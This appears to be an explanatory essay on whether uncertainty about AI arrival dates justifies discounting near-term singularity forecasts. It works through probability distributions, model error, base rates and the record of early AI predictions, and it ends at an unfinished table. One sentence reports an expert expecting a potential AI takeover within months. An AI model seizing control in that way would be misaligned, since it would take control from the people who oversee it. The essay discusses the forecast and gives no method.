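# Does uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive justify discounting predictions of a near-term singularity?

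## What near-term singularity predictions say, and what it means to discount them

A technological singularity is a point at which progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes so fast that human life changes beyond what people could have foreseen. For decades, mostly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers discussed the idea. By late 2026, one well-known group of forecasters thought that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and several heads of technology companies had announced that the singularity had begun.

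A common argument is that predictions of an early singularity deserve little confidence because nobody can know the date. Technological forecasts have often failed, and nobody can foresee discoveries that nobody has made. How strong this argument is depends on which event the forecasters predict and what probability they give it, and on what "little confidence" would mean for people's beliefs and actions.

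### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, he reasoned, so a machine far more intelligent than any person could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He held that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century.

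In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument and called what comes after "the Singularity". John von Neumann had already used the word in conversation about ever-accelerating technology, but for Vinge the essential feature was greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the world stop working. He thought it might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

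The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea of the singularity to a mass audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined it as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly (quoted in MIT Libraries, *Year 145*, 2011). In his 2006 magazine article *Reinventing humanity*, he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and people to merge with their machines.

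Kurzweil put the singularity itself at about 2045. The research group AI Impacts reconstructs his arithmetic in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He estimated the thinking of all living humans at 10²⁶ calculations per second. In the early 2030s, he expected, a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That trillion would buy a billion times as much, so each year's new hardware would match the thinking of all living humans. Kurzweil nonetheless dated the singularity to the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new hardware would provide a billion times that. AI Impacts found it unclear why the earlier point would not already be disruptive enough. The same curve gives a date in the early 2030s or the mid-2040s, depending on how much change counts as a singularity.

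### Singularity, AGI and their neighbours

People who discuss these dates also use several other terms, often interchangeably. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at those tasks. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, regardless of how it performs on tests.

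An intelligence explosion is the feedback loop that Good described, in which AI improves AI research, which yields better AI, faster and faster. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* describes a version in which the gains come over months or years, mostly from better software that gets more out of existing computing power.

One of these can happen without the others. Companies might build AGI that the economy takes decades to absorb. A feedback loop might start and then stall for lack of data or hardware. Kurzweil left sixteen years between human-level machines and the singularity, while Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after the first superhuman intelligence. So a forecast of AGI by 2029 supports a forecast of a singularity by 2029 only with a further argument that the first would quickly lead to the second.

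In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people may have in mind when they give a number of years: a system gains some given ability, AI affects the physical world, human decisions can no longer change the outcome, AI runs AI research without people, AIs are visibly in charge, and everyone is dead.

### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

In AI forecasting, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. The forecaster divides 100% among the coming years and a final category for "much later or never". A forecast reported as a single year leaves out how widely that probability is spread.

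| Date of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 15% | 33% |
| 2029 | 12% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027. The median, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is 2030. The 80% interval, which excludes the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2027 to 2050. This forecaster could answer both "2027" and "2030" without contradicting herself. Although 2027 is the most likely year, she gives an 82% chance that it will pass without the event.

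*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the source of the best-known date in the debate, describes in detail a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Co-author Eli Lifland recalled in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing started. Co-author Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) that by publication Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only his mode, the single most likely year. Alexander and other members of the team had later medians, and he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move faster.

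A year later, *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord at Forethought, reported Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In that distribution, 2027 had a third meaning, as the early end of the 80% interval. Ord also expected trouble when 2027 came, because so many news outlets had reported an illustrative scenario as a precise prediction.

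### Forecasts in late 2026

Company leaders give the earliest dates for the singularity. Kahn (2026) collected several of their claims in *Welcome to the singularity*, for Fortune magazine. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that the singularity had started, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in July. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered it on 1 January. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said only that the world was in "the foothills" of it.

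As Kahn reports them, these statements include no probability and no test that could prove them wrong. They also rest on modest definitions. Clark defines the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that humans struggle to follow. Stripe pointed to growth in its own business, where incorporations through one of its services had more than doubled, and new sign-ups had risen by half in a year. Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that human life is about to change in ways no one could foresee.

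In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach two levels of capability. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the contributors thought this would likely happen in 2027. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The contributors put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

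These numbers were new. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no further change. Then METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Their simple extrapolations of several trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

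Other close observers read the same evidence more cautiously, some only slightly. Mowshowitz put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He also reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Tadepalli (2026) objected in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR had measured the automation of AI research, which need not lead to superintelligence.

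Larger panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI specialists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

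Those years need care, because they are conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. The dates apply only if that happens. Multiplying through gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the year at which the overall chance passes one half slips to the later 2050s. (This is approximate, since the medians of two separate answers do not strictly multiply.)

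Definitions also don't explain the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. LEAP's main text describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That requires less skill than beating the top experts at virtually everything, yet the panel's date is more than twenty years later. Requiring commercial sale, limited cost and majority agreement would add some delay, and a footnote on the same page gives a stricter wording that mentions top human performance. The survey also came half a year before METR's report. But most of the difference looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

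The panel's answers also depend on how the question is asked. When asked how AI would rank among technologies by 2040, experts on average gave a 24% chance that it would rank alongside agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank alongside the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, while the same panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may come from comparing averages with medians, but some respondents evidently expect AI to transform the world before most of their colleagues would call it AGI.

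An earlier report on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. It also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI laboratories were warning about.

### Three ways to discount a prediction

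Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. A reader who settles on 15% is discounting in belief, which means assigning a lower probability than the forecaster does. For example, Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which predates the November revisions, spelled out what that would have to mean and put the chance at around 6%.

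Another reader may think the forecaster is overconfident and widen the distribution, spreading the same total probability over more years. She can do this without moving the median. Widening can raise or lower the probability of an early date, depending on the original distribution.

Discounting a prediction in action means giving it less weight in plans than its probability and stakes warrant, while leaving the probability itself unchanged. Forethought gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. He carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts also find that outcome credible. He does not dispute the 20% estimate, but he gives it no weight in his plans. A planner who spends little on a remote and minor risk is not discounting it in this sense, because its probability and stakes warrant little spending.

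The size of a discount matters as much as its kind, because a "near-term prediction" can mean either that a singularity is more likely than not within about five years or, more weakly, that it has a substantial probability in that time. Someone who cuts a forecast from 60% to 30% has rejected the stronger claim but still accepts the weaker one.

### The argument for discounting

With these distinctions in hand, the case against giving much credence to an early singularity runs as follows.

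1. Past forecasts of major new technologies, machine intelligence among them, have often failed.
2. The date of a singularity depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and nobody can foresee the content of future knowledge.
3. Ideas of what is possible keep changing, so the outcomes that people can list today are probably not all the outcomes there are.
4. Therefore, confidence in an early date should be low.

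Premise 1 rests on the record of past predictions. Vinge was already responding to this objection in 1993, when he mentioned the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Good's forecast for the twentieth century is one of the failures. The reasoning takes a base rate, the frequency of some kind of event in the past, as the starting probability for the next case. Somebody has to choose the reference class, which is the set of past cases that supplies the rate. Forecasts can also fail in either direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most recent forecasts of AI had expected too little.

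Premise 2 is a point of principle, so it would be just as strong if every earlier forecast had come true. Anyone who could describe today the discovery that makes superintelligence possible would, in effect, have already made it. If the date depends on such discoveries, it seems nobody can work out the date either. Vinge described a similar problem among science-fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate past superhuman intelligence.

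Premise 3 concerns the list of outcomes. A forecaster can divide her 100% only among possibilities she has thought of. If she has never thought of an international halt to AI training, for example, she has given it no probability, and when she does think of it, she has to take probability from other outcomes. Philosophers call this discovery of new possibilities "awareness growth". People's ideas about the future have changed greatly before. Vinge noted that writers had once set their most fantastic inventions millions of years in the future, but that by 1993 their extrapolations led to an unknowable future that would arrive soon.

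All three premises are meant to raise one's estimate of model error, the chance that the reasoning behind a forecast is mistaken. Someone who asserts the conclusion may mean that an early singularity is improbable, which is a discount in belief, or that nobody should trust a narrow range of dates, which is a call for a wider distribution. Some people will go further and treat the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they prefer within the credible range. According to Forethought, Ord worries that many government ministers will do this once an expert has explained how broad that range is.

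## What a wider spread of dates does to the chance of an early one

If a forecaster's best guess for the arrival of transformative AI is far in the future, becoming less certain of it generally means she has to raise her probability of an early arrival. People who call an AI forecast overconfident usually assume that more uncertainty would make an early date less likely, but that is true only in some cases.

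### Spreading the dates around a fixed median

Suppose a forecaster describes the wait for transformative AI with a lognormal distribution, a common choice for waiting times. The logarithm of the wait then follows a bell curve, so the wait is never negative and has a long tail of late dates. Its parameters are the median, m, and sigma (σ), which sets how widely the dates spread in proportion to the median. When σ is 0.5, the 80% interval runs from about half the median to about twice the median. When σ is 1, it runs from a little over a quarter of the median to 3.6 times the median.

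The probability that the event happens within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where T is the wait, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

A wider spread lowers the probability of arrival within four years for a forecaster whose median is 3 years, but raises it for one whose median is 10 years. For the 3-year median, the calculation starts from ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Dividing by a σ of 0.5 gives 0.58, and 72% of the bell curve lies below that point. With a σ of 1, the result is 0.29 and the share falls to 61%. For the 10-year median, the calculation starts from ln(4/10), or about −0.92. A σ of 0.5 gives −1.83 and a probability of 3%, while a σ of 1 gives −0.92 and a probability of 18%.

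| Spread (σ) | Chance within four years, median 3 years | Chance within four years, median 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 3% |
| 1 | 61% | 18% |
| 2 | 56% | 32% |

Widening the spread around a fixed median moves both forecasters' probabilities towards 50%, one from above and one from below. Neither crosses 50%, because half of each distribution always lies before its median. So a critic who objects only that the 72% forecast is too narrow cannot get it below 50%. To do that, she has to move the median later, which requires some reason to expect slow progress.

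The same limit applies to the November forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz, who put the chance somewhat under one half, was also disagreeing about the median. Tadepalli gives an argument that could justify a later median. He thinks Anthropic has probably expanded the computing power it uses for experiments faster than before, which would mean that less of its recent acceleration is due to AI. A critic who cites only uncertainty makes no such claim about what is driving progress.

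A forecaster who is told to be less certain also needs to know what to hold fixed. The table holds the median fixed, but people who imagine more uncertainty often hold something else fixed. Suppose a forecaster keeps her single most likely date at 3 years and raises σ from 0.5 to 1. Her median then moves from 3.9 years to 8.2, and her chance of arrival within four years falls from 53% to 24%. Keeping the most likely date fixed is natural when that date is close, because there is much more room for later dates than for earlier ones. If she instead keeps the average wait at 10 years, the same change in σ raises her chance of arrival within four years from 6% to 34%.

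Later medians also tend to come with wider spreads. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should on average shrink its uncertainty, but that the uncertainty might grow if timelines lengthened, because the probability would then spread over more years at the late end.

### Two published distributions

Real forecasts are already wide. Ord, writing for Forethought, describes a distribution that Kokotajlo gave before METR's report. The most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gives a 28% chance that it will arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% at any later time.

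Ord imagines Kokotajlo explaining this to a policymaker, who replies that Kokotajlo evidently has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is a fair summary, though it understates how much information the distribution contains. Someone can have "no idea" in this sense and still assign a 10% chance to arrival within a year.

Ord's distribution is for the arrival date of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives in the next five years.

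The early halves of Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions have nearly the same shape. Kokotajlo's median is about four years away, and the early end of his interval is about one year away. Ord's median is twelve years away, and his early end is three years away. In both cases the early end is a quarter as far off as the median, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.1 in a lognormal distribution. With that spread and a median of twelve years, the chance of arrival within five years is 21%, close to Ord's own figure. With the same median and a σ of 0.5, the chance would be 4%. Ord argues for humility about dates, and so he gives arrival within five years about five times the probability that a more confident forecaster with the same median would. He therefore wants governments to hedge against an early arrival.

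He argues for a wide range of dates because well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that an equally competent person who disagrees sees the matter more clearly. As a rough substitute for a view of one's own, he suggests averaging the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped considerably. Kokotajlo's distribution has since moved later, and Erdil's has moved earlier.

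Ord also suspects that some of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. On Ord's distribution, it is true both that AI could transform the world within a few years and that ten or twenty years is more likely.

### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

A forecaster who widens her distribution still trusts her basic account of how AI develops. She may also doubt the account. Perhaps she has extrapolated the wrong trend, or left out an obstacle that nobody has noticed. She can allow for this model error by averaging two probabilities:

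p = w × (her model's probability) + (1 − w) × (an outside estimate)

The weight w is her confidence in her own reasoning. The outside estimate is what she would believe if she threw that reasoning away.

Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 60% chance that transformative AI will arrive by some date, and an outside estimate gives 10%. If she weights them equally, her estimate falls to 35%, a drop of less than half. A sceptic whose own reasoning gives 1% would move to 5.5% by the same method, more than five times his original estimate.

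Allowing for model error changes extreme probabilities the most. If the sceptic gives even a tenth of his weight to the 10% estimate, his probability cannot fall below 1%, however strong he finds his own argument. The forecaster would also have to doubt her own reasoning heavily to reach a negligible probability. If she averages her 60% equally with an outside estimate of zero, she still gets 30%. To reach 5%, she would have to give her own reasoning a weight of only one-twelfth.

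The result then depends heavily on where the outside estimate comes from. Superforecasters are an obvious source, but in the forecasts that Todd scored they were among those who underestimated AI progress most. Nearly everyone else underestimated it too, usually by less, so most forecasters would have been less accurate if they had moved towards the superforecasters' numbers. An outside estimate therefore needs to be justified like any other, although one eighteen-month period doesn't show that superforecasters will be a bad guide for the next five years.

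The AI Futures Project has publicly made this kind of correction. When *AI 2027* came out in 2025, its timelines model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland put his own median at 2030, partly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. The group's August 2026 update reported that he still thought 2030 had been the better estimate. He again set his forecast later than the model's, but by less, because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

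Halstead made a similar cut. The model gave a 70% chance that AI would automate coding by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He would get the same 60% by giving six-sevenths of his weight to the model's 70% and one-seventh to the possibility that the model is worthless and coding has no chance of full automation by 2030.

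However, Halstead considered omissions that could shorten the step from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at everything, as well as ones that could lengthen it. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months for this step, to allow for bottlenecks that the model might have missed. In many simulations, he also set a maximum of two, five or ten years, because the model left out the possibility that AI would speed up the design and production of chips.

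Lifland and colleagues chart forecasts for automated coding in which Halstead was much less certain of the date than Kokotajlo, yet gave the same 10% chance of arrival by January 2027. Their medians were fourteen months apart, at November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. Kokotajlo reached 90% in April 2030, Halstead in January 2050, and Lifland in 2070. Kokotajlo had become slightly more confident in August, because three ways of estimating the date had given similar answers.

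Three months later the model proved wrong in the other direction, when METR's estimate implied an acceleration that was very unlikely even under Kokotajlo's version. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than automated coding, in 2027. If they are right, even the old model's forecast of December 2028 for an automated coder was too late, and Lifland's 2025 correction made his forecast less accurate.

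Kokotajlo's changes of mind give a rough sense of how much doubt is reasonable. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows his median moving from 2028, as of April 2025, to December 2030, as of January 2026. The first figure is for the intelligence explosion and the second is for AGI, so they are not strictly comparable. By November 2026, he and his colleagues gave top-expert-dominating AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. A median that moves almost three years later in nine months, and then about as far back in ten, should come with an interval wider than a year or two.

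### The chance that it never happens

A lognormal distribution assumes that the event happens eventually. A sceptic who doubts this needs a separate probability that it never happens. Civilisation might collapse first, governments might ban the technology permanently, or machines might never become capable enough.

The corrected chance of arrival within four years is the chance that the event ever happens, times the chance that it comes within four years if it does. With a 20% chance of "never", the 72% in the table becomes 57% and the 18% becomes 14%. The median also moves later. For a forecaster with a median of 10 years and a σ of 1, it moves to almost 14 years. A forecaster who thinks "never" more likely than not has no median date, because her overall probability of arrival never reaches one half.

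Unlike a wider spread, an added chance of "never" lowers the probability of every date, and by the same proportion. A moderate chance of "never" therefore lowers a forecast only moderately. To bring a 60% forecast down to 10% in this way, a sceptic must believe there is a five-in-six chance that the event will never happen. Not knowing the date does not support such a strong claim about what machines or societies can do.

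A deliberate slowdown has the same effect on near-term dates, although it only postpones the event. The AI Futures Project decided only in August to exclude slowdowns from its forecasts, after finding that its members had been treating them inconsistently. A reader who wants to predict what will actually happen therefore has to adjust for a slowdown herself. If she puts the chance of one that would rule out 2027 at 25%, the group's 35–65% probability of top-expert-dominating AI falls to roughly 26–49%.

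### Radical agnosticism

Some people think the future of AI is too uncertain for numerical estimates like those used so far. The economist Tyler Cowen defended this view in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argued that people at the start of printing or fossil fuels had little idea what would follow, and that nobody today can predict even the medium-term results of AI. In his view, long chains of argument create an illusion of predictability. They also lean towards pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything could end than how it could keep working. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely and human extinction as one distant possibility among many.

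Cowen was writing about whether AI would destroy humanity, and his view of timing does little to support scepticism about an early singularity. He called AI a truly transformational advance and thought the long period without radical technological change would end "probably pretty soon".

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the fallacy as concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He thought people had made the same mistake about AI timelines for years, reasoning from "nobody knows when" to "not soon". He wrote that when nobody has any idea when something will happen, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'".

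This charge is a little unfair to Cowen, who expected great upheaval and had funded work on making AI safe. He also gave separate reasons for going ahead: the benefits could be immense, the old stability was ending anyway, and he preferred that America stay in the lead. But the charge does fit one step of his argument. If nobody can foresee where AI leads, nobody can call extinction "distant", because that is a judgement of probability.

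An early arrival can be likely even if, as Cowen rightly says, every specific scenario is unlikely. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. One could list a hundred things its crew might want, including killing everybody, but that wouldn't make the danger 1%. The possibilities aren't equally likely, and anyone could shrink each one's share by adding more to the list. Similarly, a forecast that gives no single year more than an 18% chance can still give a 55% chance of arrival within four years, because an early arrival can happen in many specific ways and their probabilities add up.

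For Our Posterity's *response to tyler cowen on ai risk* adds that Cowen had also called recent AI progress impossible to predict, and that he was wrong.

### Extraordinary claims and low base rates

Cowen has a better argument available. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he says that people worried about AI risk need to make a more convincing case. In terms of probability, the argument is that extraordinary events are rare, so a claim that one is about to happen starts from a low base rate and needs strong evidence.

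Suppose only agriculture and the industrial revolution count as transformations on the right scale. That is two in about ten thousand years, so the chance of one in any given five-year period, before considering other evidence, is roughly 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if a transformation is coming than if it isn't. To raise the probability from 0.1% to 10%, the evidence must be about 110 times as likely if a transformation is coming. To raise it to 50%, the evidence must be about a thousand times as likely.

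Long arguments rarely have that much force. Cowen mocked the "nine-part argument" typical of the field with good reason, because if each of nine necessary steps has a 90% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are right, the whole argument has a 39% chance.

Alexander replies that people can pick whichever base rate suits them. None of a hundred major inventions since farming began has killed humanity, but by his reckoning, every time a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, the predecessor died out. Estimates based on how long people have already waited for AI give other rates. So no base rate is beyond dispute, but that doesn't make them all equally good, and Cowen's defenders can fairly answer that a singularity is rare on almost any count.

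A more serious difficulty is that strong evidence can outweigh very low starting odds. We can believe a newspaper's report of last night's winning lottery number, despite odds of millions to one against that number, because the paper would hardly ever print it if it were wrong. The 0.1% figure applies to a five-year period about which we know nothing else. Hardly any of the periods in those ten thousand years had computers, and none before the present had machines that were speeding up their own development. The evidence for something unusual is overwhelming if the alternative is an ordinary stretch of history, but much weaker if the alternative is that AI gets as far as it has and then stalls. Most of the serious disagreement is about how much weaker it is.

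The base-rate argument deserves more weight than radical agnosticism, but it relies on knowing that such transformations have been rare, so it is not an argument from ignorance.

### What total ignorance implies

Alexander's own rule is that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% chance. His example is the claim that "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up. Anyone who gives a different number is relying on further information and should say what it is.

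This is a case of the principle of indifference, which is to give possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how people divide up the possibilities. AI arriving within four years gets 50% if the only alternative is that it does not, but a third if people split that alternative into "in four to eight years" and "later or never". Applying the 50% rule to each of the three would give a total of 150%.

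Choosing finer divisions does not help. Suppose someone knows only that the wait is between 1 and 100 years.

- If she treats every year as equally likely, the chance of arrival within four years is 3%.
- If she treats every proportional step as equally likely, so that the wait is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 years as between 10 and 100, the chance is 30%.
- If she thinks of a fixed amount of work left to do and treats every speed of progress as equally likely, the chance is 76%.

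All three are honest attempts to assume nothing. They disagree because being indifferent between waits is incompatible with being indifferent between speeds.

Alexander raised this same objection to the list of a hundred scenarios, but it also counts against his own rule whenever the question has any content. The question about bloxors can only be divided into yes and no. But anyone who understands "within four years" knows that it is part of a longer period, so they are not totally ignorant. His demand that people justify the number they give still holds, and it applies to 50% as much as to 1%.

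### Using a range of probabilities

Another response is to accept a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In the theory of imprecise probabilities, a person's belief may be a set of probability distributions, all of which she considers compatible with her evidence. If she cannot choose between medians of 3 and 10 years, or between σ values of 0.5 and 1, her probability of arrival within four years ranges from 3% to 72%.

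Bets can give such a range a meaning. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI arrives within four years. Someone whose range is 5–40% will buy the ticket for less than $5 and sell it for more than $40. At prices in between, her beliefs don't require her to do either. Someone with a precise probability of 20% would switch from buying to selling at exactly $20, which may be more exact than the evidence justifies.

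This captures what is right in Cowen's agnosticism without calling every scenario unlikely. Its drawbacks are that the ends of the range can be as arbitrary as the single number they replace, and that evidence may fail to narrow it. Suppose a person puts the probability that AI is near at 1–50%, then learns something ten times as likely to be true if AI is near than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the bottom of the range rises to 9% and the top to 91%. Every distribution in her set has moved towards an early date, but the range is wider than before. If she had started with everything between 0 and 100%, no amount of such evidence would change her range, since some starting values are so close to zero that the evidence hardly moves them.

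A range of probabilities can also leave a decision unsettled. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of an early arrival is above 10%. Someone whose range is 5–40% needs a further rule to decide, such as acting on the highest probability in the range or on some point within it. Always acting on the lowest would in practice discount the prediction of an early arrival, and the range alone gives no reason to do that.

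## The record of failed technological forecasts before the 2020s

The first premise of the argument for discounting is that forecasts of major technologies, and of machine intelligence in particular, have often failed. People who rely on this premise usually mean that the predicted dates were too early, and they infer that today's early dates probably are too. Some forecasts from AI's early history did predict dates that were too early, although fewer than its reputation suggests. Experts on other technologies have predicted dates that were too late as well as too early.

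### What the early AI researchers predicted

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the predictions that critics cite most. In a 1957 talk, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length, they expected four things within ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
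- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements".

The prediction that a computer would be world chess champion came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The prediction that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem had also failed by the 1967 deadline. The other two, about music and psychology, are hard to score. Simon mentioned in the talk that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge had found it aesthetically interesting. The psychology prediction allowed theories to take the form of qualitative statements about computer programs, a test that almost any theory in psychology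 can pass.

Simon never conceded that he had been wrong. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport about the chess prediction, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

None of the four described human-level AI. Simon did say that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems that people can, but he dated this only to "a visible future". He is most often criticized for saying that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date that claim to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many famous AI predictions to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that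 people will keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But a worker can have a comparative advantage over a machine that does everything better, so the passage doesn't weaken Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do, which was still far from true in 1980.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". (He died in 2016.) In 1967 he wrote more confidently that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that prediction failed in the 1990s.

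A third prediction comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine, which quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Other researchers complained that the reporter had invented quotations, and the article called Alan Turing "Ronald". It also suggested that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor. Lists of failed forecasts still include the quotation, but they should warn readers that it may not be genuine.

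I. J. Good's forecasts are more useful because he attached ranges to them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided it came within a century at all, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he put the resulting explosion of scientific progress at 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. His date had slipped by sixteen years in eight, and every range he gave has now passed. His dates were too early and his ranges far too narrow. If he meant the 1959 range as an 80% interval, it corresponds to a σ of about 0.3, compared with about 1.1 for the distributions that Kokotajlo and Ord gave in 2026.

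Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts have not failed yet. In the summary of his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of AI predictions, therefore marks him wrong as of 2023, but it omits the range he gives in the essay itself, which runs to 2030. Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, improvements in computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s because designers could no longer manage the complexity.

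Kurzweil's main dates, 2029 and 2045, are still ahead, but some of his shorter-range predictions can already be checked. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used volunteers to assess the predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which did surprisingly well. Kurzweil's own assessment of his record was much less accurate, and this made Armstrong and his co-authors more doubtful about his later predictions.

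| Forecaster | Event | Date given | Outcome |
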